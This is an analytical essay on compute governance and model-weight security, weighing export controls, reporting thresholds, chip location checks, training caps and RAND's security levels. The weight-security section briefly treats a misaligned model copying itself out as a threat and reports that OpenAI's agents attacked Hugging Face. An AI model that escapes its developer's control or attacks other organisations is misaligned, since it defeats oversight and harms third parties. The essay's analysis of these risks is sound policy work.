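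Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented chips could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The Commerce Department responded with a rule on 16 November 2026. According to the summary in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give companies based in China or other restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

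Congress may go further. By 4 December its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-grade chips to China for at least 18 months, the Match Act would restrict chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track the chips they export.

Two senators who support the bills have very different views of AI. At a hearing on 3 December, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the Republican chairman Tim Scott described a global race that America must win. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called for an end to the "unlimited development" of AI. Scott approved the three bills for the defence package that same day, and Warren backs all three. Their support for the bills doesn't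 show which of them wanted American companies to go faster.

### Four instruments under one name

Export controls limit who can buy chips or the machines that make them. The other policies under debate are reporting thresholds, location checks and caps on training.

A reporting threshold requires a developer to disclose or test a model if training it took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26. Companies may still build models above either threshold.

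Location checks are meant to catch smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal that returns after 4 milliseconds has covered at most 1,200 kilometres, and the chip must be within 600 kilometres. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, couldn't reply to a server in Malaysia within 4 milliseconds.

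Caps forbid training above a certain size. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets one at 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the level at which California's law requires disclosure.

The recommendation "pass the Chip Security Act" has meant three different policies, depending on when it was written. When senators introduced the bill in May 2025, it called for tracking the location of chips. The version that a House committee passed 42 to 0 in March 2026 didn't require location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The December version calls for either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

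### Keeping a democratic lead over China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for export controls from a forecast that transformative AI will have arrived by 2028. It puts American systems at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and estimates that tighter controls and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. Anthropic wants that lead because it expects that the countries that build the best AI first will set the rules for it, and fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use such AI for automated repression and military advantage.

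The argument depends on chips remaining the bottleneck for the few years that matter. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic also argues that better algorithms can't make up for the shortage, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

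Timelines matter here, though not to the exact year. In January 2025, Amodei forecast 2026 or 2027. His company now says 2028, and its recommendation is the same. A change from 2028 to 2045 would matter, because China would have nearly two decades to build its own chip industry, and the controls might stop working before the AI they were meant to influence arrived.

Some of Amodei's reasons for backing export controls come from worry about racing. When ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, asked how he could warn about races and still back the controls, he answered that the two "aren't really opposed". He argued that if America and China are neck and neck, both have good reason to keep pushing, whereas a lead would give one of them room to be careful. He applies the same reasoning to his more recent call to slow down. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that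 the size of the lead over China limits how much democracies can slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he gives another reason, that export controls kept options open while nobody knew what form the risks would take. His support for controls is therefore at least partly overdetermined, since he could stop worrying about Chinese military power and still want them to gain time for safety work.

All of these reasons would fail if China could make or smuggle millions of competitive chips anyway. Amodei argued in his essay on DeepSeek that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would find it hard to hide ten billion. Since then, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, which is more than his lower figure but still well below ten billion. Anthropic treats such cases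 as a reason for stricter enforcement, and that position is consistent with the evidence so far. It would be much weaker if smuggling reached tens of billions of dollars a year.

### Deterrence between rival states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect AI to become a dominant source of military power, but they doubt that a state would let a rival pull ahead. A state that saw another making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centres. Knowing this should discourage each side from trying. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

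*Superintelligence Strategy* supports chip controls mainly as a means of non-proliferation. It proposes that governments treat advanced chips somewhat like enriched uranium, recording where each one is and preventing smugglers from supplying terrorists and rogue states. Licences and location checks would serve this purpose. The plan does not need a cap on training, because its aim is for the great powers to go on competing below the level that provokes sabotage.

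A strategy of deterrence and competition doesn't depend on AI being easy to align. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) repeats a published list of experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from loss of control over superintelligence. Hendrycks gave 80 per cent in 2023, up from 20 per cent in 2021, and Yudkowsky gave more than 95 per cent. Both estimates are very high, yet Hendrycks later co-wrote such a strategy, while Yudkowsky wants a halt. Their beliefs about states may explain more of this difference than their beliefs about AI, because deterrence relies on each power acting to protect itself and a lasting halt relies on the powers keeping an agreement.

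The case for deterrence would fail if states could hide their AI projects or protect them from sabotage, or if they couldn't tell a rival's bid for dominance from ordinary commercial research. The case for tracking chips could still hold, since terrorists would be just as dangerous, but it would fail if a group could do comparable harm with AI that runs on ordinary computers.

### Making an international halt verifiable

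Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it matters much who has the chips, because they expect an American superintelligence to kill everyone as surely as a Chinese one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they suggest nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence only above the computing power of about 750 H100s, nearly 50 times the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow. It counts only the computing power that a data centre offers to companies from restricted countries.

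Chips serve a different purpose in this plan. Governments that agreed to stop would each worry that another was cheating, and monitored chips would let them check. The plan's supporters must therefore be optimistic enough about cooperation to believe that the United States and China could both come to see superintelligence as a threat to themselves, and that they would keep to an agreement they could verify. Supporters don't have to expect superintelligence soon. If it were 20 years away, governments would have more time to negotiate, and it would be just as dangerous when it arrived.

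Amadori and colleagues trace the disagreement between this group and people who want to win the race to different beliefs about whether researchers will learn to align superintelligence in time. Both groups often expect superintelligence soon, and both think a misaligned one would be impossible to control. A reliable alignment method would remove the main reason for the halt, which Scher and colleagues want to last only until someone can develop superintelligence safely.

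A different discovery would make the halt unenforceable without removing the reason for it. If someone found a way to train dangerous systems on a dozen chips, inspectors could no longer find violators by looking for large data centres. Scher and colleagues anticipate this, so their draft agreement also restricts research that would make training more efficient. They concede that the agreement would forgo some benefits of AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian power, but they think racing is worse.

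### Visibility for regulators who are unsure

Some people support compute governance because they don't know how large the risk is. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, or act destructively by itself, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have missed the real dangers and created pointless paperwork. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, including California's SB 53. A compute threshold is a convenient way to decide which developers such laws should cover, because a company knows before training a model roughly how much computing power it will use.

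This position requires few forecasts. Its supporters need to believe that disclosure imposes little burden, that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models, and that regulators will use what they learn. They can be agnostic about timelines and alignment, and they don't need cooperation from other countries.

Someone who became sure that AI was harmless would see no point in the reports, while someone who became sure of serious danger would want more than reports. Amodei has moved towards the second view. By 2026 he considered the risks "clearly here", and he now proposes that independent evaluators test every model above a compute threshold for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that government be able to block any model that fails. He adds that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes,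 and that stricter measures may then be necessary. His earlier support for transparency did not mean that he thought the danger was small.

### Where supporters would oppose each other

The table shows what each argument implies for the four instruments. Some entries are inferences from an argument's logic, since few authors discuss all four.

| Reason for compute governance | Export controls | Reporting or testing thresholds | Location checks | Cap on training |
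|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic lead | Yes, strict ones against China | Yes, for the developers' own safety | Yes, against smuggling to China | No, although Amodei wants democracies to limit the pace together |
| Deterrence and non-proliferation | Yes, above all against terrorists and rogue states | Optional | Yes, for all advanced chips | No |
| Verifiable halt | Insufficient, because the limits must bind every country | Yes, for training below the cap | Yes, in every country | Yes, worldwide |
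| Visibility under uncertainty | A separate question | Yes, this is the main instrument | Only if they help to show who has large clusters | Not on present evidence |

Supporters of a lead and supporters of a halt would disagree about how American chips should be used. Anthropic wants democracies to share chips freely among themselves and use them to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues would monitor nearly all of those chips and stop the training Anthropic wants them for. In their view, export controls without a halt may delay one competitor while the others continue towards the same disaster.

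The conflict between Anthropic and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* is subtler. Both plans include tight control of chips, but they make opposite predictions about how China would respond if the controls worked very well. Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028 gives America a "commanding and expanding lead", which Anthropic believes would deter aggression and make China more willing to talk about safety. A Chinese leader who read that scenario might well see a bid for dominance, which *Superintelligence Strategy* expects rivals to sabotage.

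Many people who want disclosure would also oppose MIRI's cap. MIRI's draft treaty would ban a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, while California's disclosure requirement wouldn't apply to a model that small.

Other combinations of recommendations are compatible. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander defends disclosure laws and also recommends that America preserve its advantage in computing power for as long as possible. He can do both because disclosure requires little computing power from developers. If the safety rule were a low cap on training, it would conflict with preserving that advantage.

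### Opponents who also want America to lead

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposes a ban on all chip sales to China without denying that America should lead. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes his reasoning. Chinese customers who can buy American chips will come to depend on them, while a ban would force Chinese companies to improve their own chips, and those companies could then compete with American ones in the rest of the world. Huang accepts some limits for national security. President Trump's position is partly similar. He has said that "whoever wins AI wins" and wants to keep Blackwell chips from China, but his administration licensed sales of the H200 there.

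Amodei replied in January 2026 that China can't be made "addicted" to American chips, because it is determined to build its own industry whatever America sells. He argued that this will take many years, and that chips sold in the meantime give China a big boost. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its main chip industry programmes years before the export controls began.

Beijing's behaviour is a problem for both sides. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of some H200 products that Washington had approved. This counts against Huang's plan, since customers whose government limits their purchases are unlikely to become dependent on American chips. But Beijing may plausibly have restricted purchases because it expects those chips to take business from Chinese chipmakers, and in that case Huang is right about what sales would do to those companies.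 Anthropic, however, quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency, though the word of one executive who would like to buy more chips isn't strong evidence.

Much of the dispute probably depends on timelines. Dependence takes years to build and exploit, so Huang's strategy makes most sense if AI competition resembles earlier contests over computers and telecommunications. Amodei rejects that comparison because he expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power within a few years. If he came to believe such AI was decades away, he should find Huang's argument more attractive. It is harder to tell whether a shorter timeline would change Huang's mind, because he also has a commercial reason to want sales in China, where he has valued the AI market at $50 billion.

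That financial interest weakens his recommendation as evidence of what he believes, since he would have a motive to make it under almost any forecast. Anthropic has an interest too, because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. These interests don't make either argument wrong, so readers still have to weigh the evidence about Huawei's output or Beijing's purchases.

Huang's belief about chip smuggling, however, isn't a crux for him. In 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At the hearing in December 2026 he acknowledged that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He still favours sales, so convincing him earlier that smuggling was real would not have changed his recommendation.

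### The dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, criticised a different instrument in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers have learned to get more out of small models through better data and training methods, and they can improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computing time. A fixed threshold may therefore miss a dangerous small model and catch a harmless large one. She recommended thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and a risk index that includes measures other than computing power.

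In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. They don't think computing power should determine by itself what precautions a developer must take. A filter can make mistakes and still be useful if the closer examination corrects them. This answers Hooker's point about harmless large models fairly well, since a false alarm leads only to some paperwork and a few tests. It answers her point about dangerous small models less well, because nobody examines a model that the filter misses.

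Anthropic concedes much of this in its own legislative proposal. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the company suggests reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute thresholds with capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. Anthropic and Hooker now seem to disagree mostly about how long a simple compute threshold will remain useful.

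Hooker's criticism has different consequences for the other instruments. Export controls could still work if Amodei is right that companies use every gain in efficiency to train smarter models, since the country with more chips would stay ahead. The criticism is more serious for a cap. Each time the computing power needed for a dangerous model fell by a factor of ten, governments would have to lower the cap by the same factor to get the same protection, and eventually they would be inspecting ordinary computers. A person can therefore agree with all of Hooker's paper and oppose reporting thresholds, but still support export controls and worry that a halt would be impossible to enforce, so "critic of compute governance" would describe them poorly.

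### How much the label and the instrument reveal

Support for compute governance in general is good evidence that an author believes advanced AI will keep needing large numbers of chips that governments can find and count, since all four arguments rely on that belief. It is also some evidence that the author thinks AI is important enough to justify the trouble. It reveals almost nothing about the author's views on timelines, alignment or cooperation, because it is compatible with Scott's race, Warren's restraint, MIRI's halt and a regulator's uncertainty.

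Some instruments reveal much more than others about an author's reasons. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that an author is equally likely to hold each of the four reasons in the table. If the author then recommends location checks and the reader rules out only the fourth reason, the probability of each of the other three rises only from 25 to 33 per cent. If the author recommends a strict worldwide cap, only the halt remains. Inference is harder in practice because authors can hold several of these reasons at once, as Amodei does, or support an instrument because their allies do.

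A call for strict export controls on China suggests that the author cares which country leads and doubts that China would soon catch up without American chips. It doesn't show whether the author wants to use the lead to go faster or to slow down safely, and for a while Amodei's recommendation seemed consistent with either aim.

The details of a policy instrument, especially the conditions for lifting it, often reveal more about the beliefs behind it than the choice of instrument does. Amodei wants democracies to deny chips to countries outside their coalition and to admit any country that meets the coalition's standards, in the hope that the whole world eventually joins. Under the draft treaty, China would join at the outset, and Chinese and American chips would stay under monitoring until someone knew how to build superintelligence safely.

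## Securing model weights: one recommendation, different adversaries

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions, that store what it learned in training. Weight security means protecting them from theft or unauthorised copying. Chip controls limit who can train a powerful model, but someone who steals the weights of a trained model can use it without training their own.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), explains why stolen weights are so valuable. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the developers also had to gather the data and improve the methods. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's design, which may be possible to work out from the weights, and computers to run the model. Nevo and colleagues put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750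 words. Once the weights are stolen, the developer can no longer monitor for misuse, and according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026) the thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute the result.

Any company would want to protect a product this expensive, so a company's general call for weight security is very weak evidence of what it expects from AI. Aschenbrenner, who wants America to win a race to superintelligence, makes the same recommendation as people who want a worldwide halt, though they are worried about different thieves.

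### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues define five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers.
- **SL2:** professionals who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort. This level doesn't cover insiders.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
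- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. The top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 of these a year.
- **SL5:** most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The same state can be the adversary at SL4 or SL5, depending on how badly it wants the model. Choosing between the levels therefore requires guessing the state's priorities as well as its abilities.

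In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. The roughly 30 experts they interviewed disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two people who fear the same government can therefore recommend different levels because they disagree about what security can achieve. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* was published in May 2026, but it doesn't show that anyone can meet the standard.

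### What developers say they meet

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, estimates that the leading AI companies are at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to attacks by states. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment at all.

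The commitments can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", once it sees evidence that its models have certain dangerous abilities. The reviewers gave this promise zero for measurable thresholds. It shows that the developer worries about criminals sooner than about states, but it gives no date for protection against states.

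In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. But its 2026 policy does cover insider threats, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders as senior as the chief executive, and it refers to RAND's SL4.

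OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, when it thought its model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was focusing particularly on the encryption that protects Astra's weights. The same month, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the company described years of internal warnings, and a former researcher said that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. In October, federal agents arrested one of its engineers on a charge of bugging an executive conference room.

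As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts Nevo and colleagues consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. Nevo and colleagues also count one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

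### Five reasons to secure the weights

One reason to secure model weights is **to deny a rival state the model**. The adversary is a foreign intelligence service, which in most American plans is China's. This argument depends on the belief that a copy would give the rival something important that it couldn't soon get another way. *AI Security Priorities* puts the possible loss at years of technological advantage. But in September 2026 American security agencies said that six Chinese companies had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs (summarised in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation doesn't require a copy of the weights, so a model's owner gains less from securing them the more a rival can learn from the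 model's outputs.

**To keep a lead that leaves time for caution.** The adversary is the same, but this argument also assumes that the leader would use its extra time on safety. Security can defeat this purpose by slowing the developer down. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that stricter standards for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Suppose a company leads by nine months and has an even chance of losing the whole lead to a theft. Without better security, it would keep an average of 4.5 months. If better security would rule out the theft, someone who only wants the longest lead should accept a delay of up to 4.5 months. Someone who thinks the company is moving too fast anyway might accept or even welcome a longer delay.

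Someone who wants to secure model weights **to stop criminals and terrorists** must believe that a stolen model would help these groups do much more harm than the models they can already download or pay to use. This argument doesn't depend on alignment or the balance of power between states. A criminal group with the weights would also escape the legal and commercial pressures that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

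One reason to secure model weights is to keep a model from copying itself out, which makes the model itself the adversary. People who support securing weights for this reason must believe that a model might be both misaligned and competent enough to get past its developer's defences. RAND's five levels don't cover this case because they all describe human attackers. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to test whether the barriers hold. Those barriers can also guard against other dangers, such as models attacking another company, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

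Some people want to secure model weights **to make an agreed halt enforceable**. The adversary is any party to the agreement that might cheat, including the company that trained the model. Governments that wanted to limit how models are used would have to monitor every running copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests keeping the weights in a few data centres that are secured even against insiders, with security that another party can verify. Supporters must believe that states would sign such an agreement and let foreigners check their compliance.

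One person can have several of these reasons at once. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of preventing the "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of the company's models, and someone could support that goal for almost any of these reasons.

### The details that separate them

The table shows what each reason implies on its own. The entries are inferences from the arguments, since few plans cover all of these points.

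| Reason | Level of protection | Deadline | Insiders or the model as threats | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny a rival state | SL4, or SL5 if the model is a top target | Before the model matters militarily | Insiders | Help with security, or run it |
| Keep a lead for safety | The same, if the delay doesn't use up the lead | Before AI greatly speeds up AI research | Insiders, and probably the model | Help with security, and allow the developer to slow down |
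| Stop criminals and terrorists | SL3 | Before a model could help them | Insiders | Set and enforce rules |
| Stop self-copying | Outside RAND's scale | During training | The model above all | Optional |
| Enforce a halt | SL5, open to inspection | Before dangerous models exist | Both | Several states inspect one another |

An author who asks only for SL3 seems to be thinking about criminals, or to doubt that anything more is achievable. Asking for SL5 suggests a concern with states, but the author could want either to beat them or to sign a treaty with them.

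People who share a goal can also disagree about the level of security it requires. *The Checklist*, a LessWrong post about what success at AI safety would involve, calls for early transformative AI to be defended against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. A commenter takes this to mean roughly SL4 and thinks it too low, given how much harm a theft would do and how tempting the target would be. Both fear states, but they differ over how hard a state would try or how much risk of theft is tolerable.

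The deadline in a security recommendation can reveal how soon its author expects very capable models. Nevo and colleagues generally advise a company to complete one level before paying for the next, but they say a company that must climb several levels within a few years may have to start at once on the measures that take longest. An author who wants work on SL5 to begin before SL3 is finished probably expects very capable models soon. The commenter on *The Checklist* sets the deadline for extreme security at the point when AI substantially accelerates AI research, rather than in a particular year, and considers such security the most important measure if timelines are short.

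The insiders a recommendation covers are also evidence of the reason behind it. Concern about ordinary staff fits nearly every reason for securing model weights, because foreign spies can recruit employees. A rule that also covers the chief executive fits best with a fear that the company's own leaders might misuse the model, though a foreign government could also pressure a chief executive.

Disagreement about the state's role is sharper. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's 2026 policy that cites RAND's judgement, the company may be unable to meet the higher security requirements alone. With an intelligence agency's help, the company would still be in charge, whereas Aschenbrenner wants a government-led project. A supporter of a halt would have reason to fear such a project if it answered to only one country. Secret defences around an American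 data centre would meet Aschenbrenner's aim but wouldn't help Chinese inspectors confirm that America was keeping its promises.

Anthropic (2026) has also proposed that the law treat the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". The state would then act as a regulator, a role compatible with all five reasons, so we can infer little from the proposal about which ones Anthropic holds.

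### Two ways to spend $100 million

Frank and Grace are imaginary advisers to an AI company that has $100 million for security. Both recommend that it secure its weights. Frank fears that China will obtain the newest model, and Grace fears that terrorists will obtain any model that could help them build a weapon.

They agree on spending the first $40 million to bring the newest model up to SL3, because RAND's higher levels include all the measures in the lower ones. Frank would put the other $60 million towards SL4 and towards protecting the company's algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make its models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that these are harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can reveal some of them in a short conversation. China has the engineers and the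 computing power to turn a stolen insight into a new model.

Grace sees little point in guarding the techniques, because a terrorist group that learned them would still need a fortune in chips and data. She would spend the $60 million to bring two older models up to SL3, since a model doesn't become less useful to a terrorist when its developer releases a better one. Frank wouldn't secure them, because Chinese companies already have models as good.

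Some news would also affect them differently. If a Chinese company built a model as capable as the newest one and kept it private, Frank would no longer have a reason to guard the newest model, but Grace still would. If the company published its model's weights, neither of them would have a reason.

### The case for open weights

Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Nevo and colleagues exclude these models from their study because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

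In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they argue that open models make advanced AI more accessible and let more people find and fix flaws, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face, for example, used open models that month to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly classified its work as an attack and blocked it.

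Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. Hugging Face benefited from that freedom. The dispute is over whether it helps defenders or attackers more, and the answer may differ between fields. Anthropic didn't sign the letter.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly against non-proliferation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Non-proliferation here means policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open weights. They think such policies can't last, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think the policies do harm, because if a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model affects every product built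 on it, and a society that relies on keeping AI scarce will be unprepared when the weights leak.

Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks. For biological weapons, that includes better screening of synthetic DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials. These precautions work whether an attacker used a stolen model, an open model or no model.

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discussed whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Narayanan and Kapoor read him as supporting restrictions on what companies may release, and replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They wrote that the gap between the best models and publicly available capabilities is "at most a few months, not years". Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K3, says that its model trails the best from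 Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some leading closed models at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software from scratch. Moonshot is describing its own product, and a small gap in programming doesn't prove an equally small gap in biology.

If the gap is a few months, preventing a theft keeps a given level of capability from criminals for only that long. But a few months can be valuable if defenders use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. Better protection against distillation could also lengthen the gap if some open models keep up partly because their developers distil closed ones.

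Biosecurity is a harder case for both sides. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that it is the most concrete catastrophic risk. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but a country can't rebuild its defences against disease in a few months, so a short delay helps less. But slow defences also make a failure much worse, which is a reason to delay as long as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can act on those now. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much of the practical skill a model can supply and on whether governments act, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that Washington has so far done little.

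### Rejecting non-proliferation and still locking the door

Someone can reject non-proliferation and still want companies to secure their weights. Google signed the July letter and keeps the weights of its Gemini models private. These positions are consistent, because a developer can believe that publishing weights should be legal and that the developer, not a thief, should decide whether to publish them.

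Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for this position. Their examples of non-proliferation don't include a company's protection of its own weights. They mention weight theft, along with the release of an open model, as a shock to prepare for. Their definition of resilience concerns the harm that follows a shock, which is compatible with trying to prevent one but doesn't require it. Weight security isn't among the eleven points of their joint essay in Asterisk with the *AI 2027* forecasters, but they agree there that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. That belief would be a reason to keep a model from copying itself out, even for someone who doesn't object to open weights in general.

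How far Narayanan and Kapoor could support securing model weights depends on the security level and on who imposes it. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. A company that pays for SL3 to keep criminals out restricts nobody else. An emergency order that put every leading model under SL5 in a government facility would meet all three conditions if it came before any demonstrated harm. It would also forbid the open releases they want to encourage.

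## Joint statements by people who disagree about AI

When people write separate plans, a reader has to judge whether they recommend the same thing before asking why. Amodei and MIRI, for example, both want governments to control AI chips, but in different ways. The signers of a joint statement all endorse the same words. They have often also stated their differences publicly, in earlier work or in comments beside their names, so a reader can see different beliefs leading to one recommendation without guessing what the beliefs are.

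### Opposed forecasts in one essay

The joint Asterisk essay of November 2025 is the most detailed example. Its authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Larsen and Kapoor attended the July 2025 workshop at Georgetown that led to the essay. Another participant, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, then brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

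Their long-run forecasts are far apart. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave medians for strong AGI ranging from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. If they are right, strong AGI won't arrive before about 2075.

However, the two groups' forecasts for the next few years are nearly the same. Both groups thought AI might outscore the best human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Neither group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

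Narayanan and Kapoor interpret benchmarks differently from *AI 2027*. They think benchmarks measure real work poorly, so a superhuman score at fixing software wouldn't show that AI could replace software engineers. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but considers it smaller, and treats some tests, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. A top score on RE-Bench should therefore affect its timelines much more than Narayanan and Kapoor's, even though both sides expected that score.

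### Where the disagreement lies

Both groups accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the result won't be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor thus accept that their own framework would have failed in that case. But two people can agree about what would follow from an event and still disagree about whether it will happen.

Suppose two forecasters both think that strong AGI within a decade would certainly transform the world, and that there is a 2 per cent chance of such a transformation without it. One gives strong AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving in time and the other gives it 3 per cent. Their overall probabilities of a transformed world are then about 61 and 5 per cent, and the whole difference comes from their disagreement about how likely strong AGI is to arrive within the decade.

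This point is easy to agree on because it follows from the definition of strong AGI. When AI takes over one task today, the people who did it can usually move to another, but strong AGI would learn the new task at least as well as they could. It is harder to agree on what limits progress towards strong AGI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that nobody can build strong AGI without a feedback loop with the real world, which would slow progress down.

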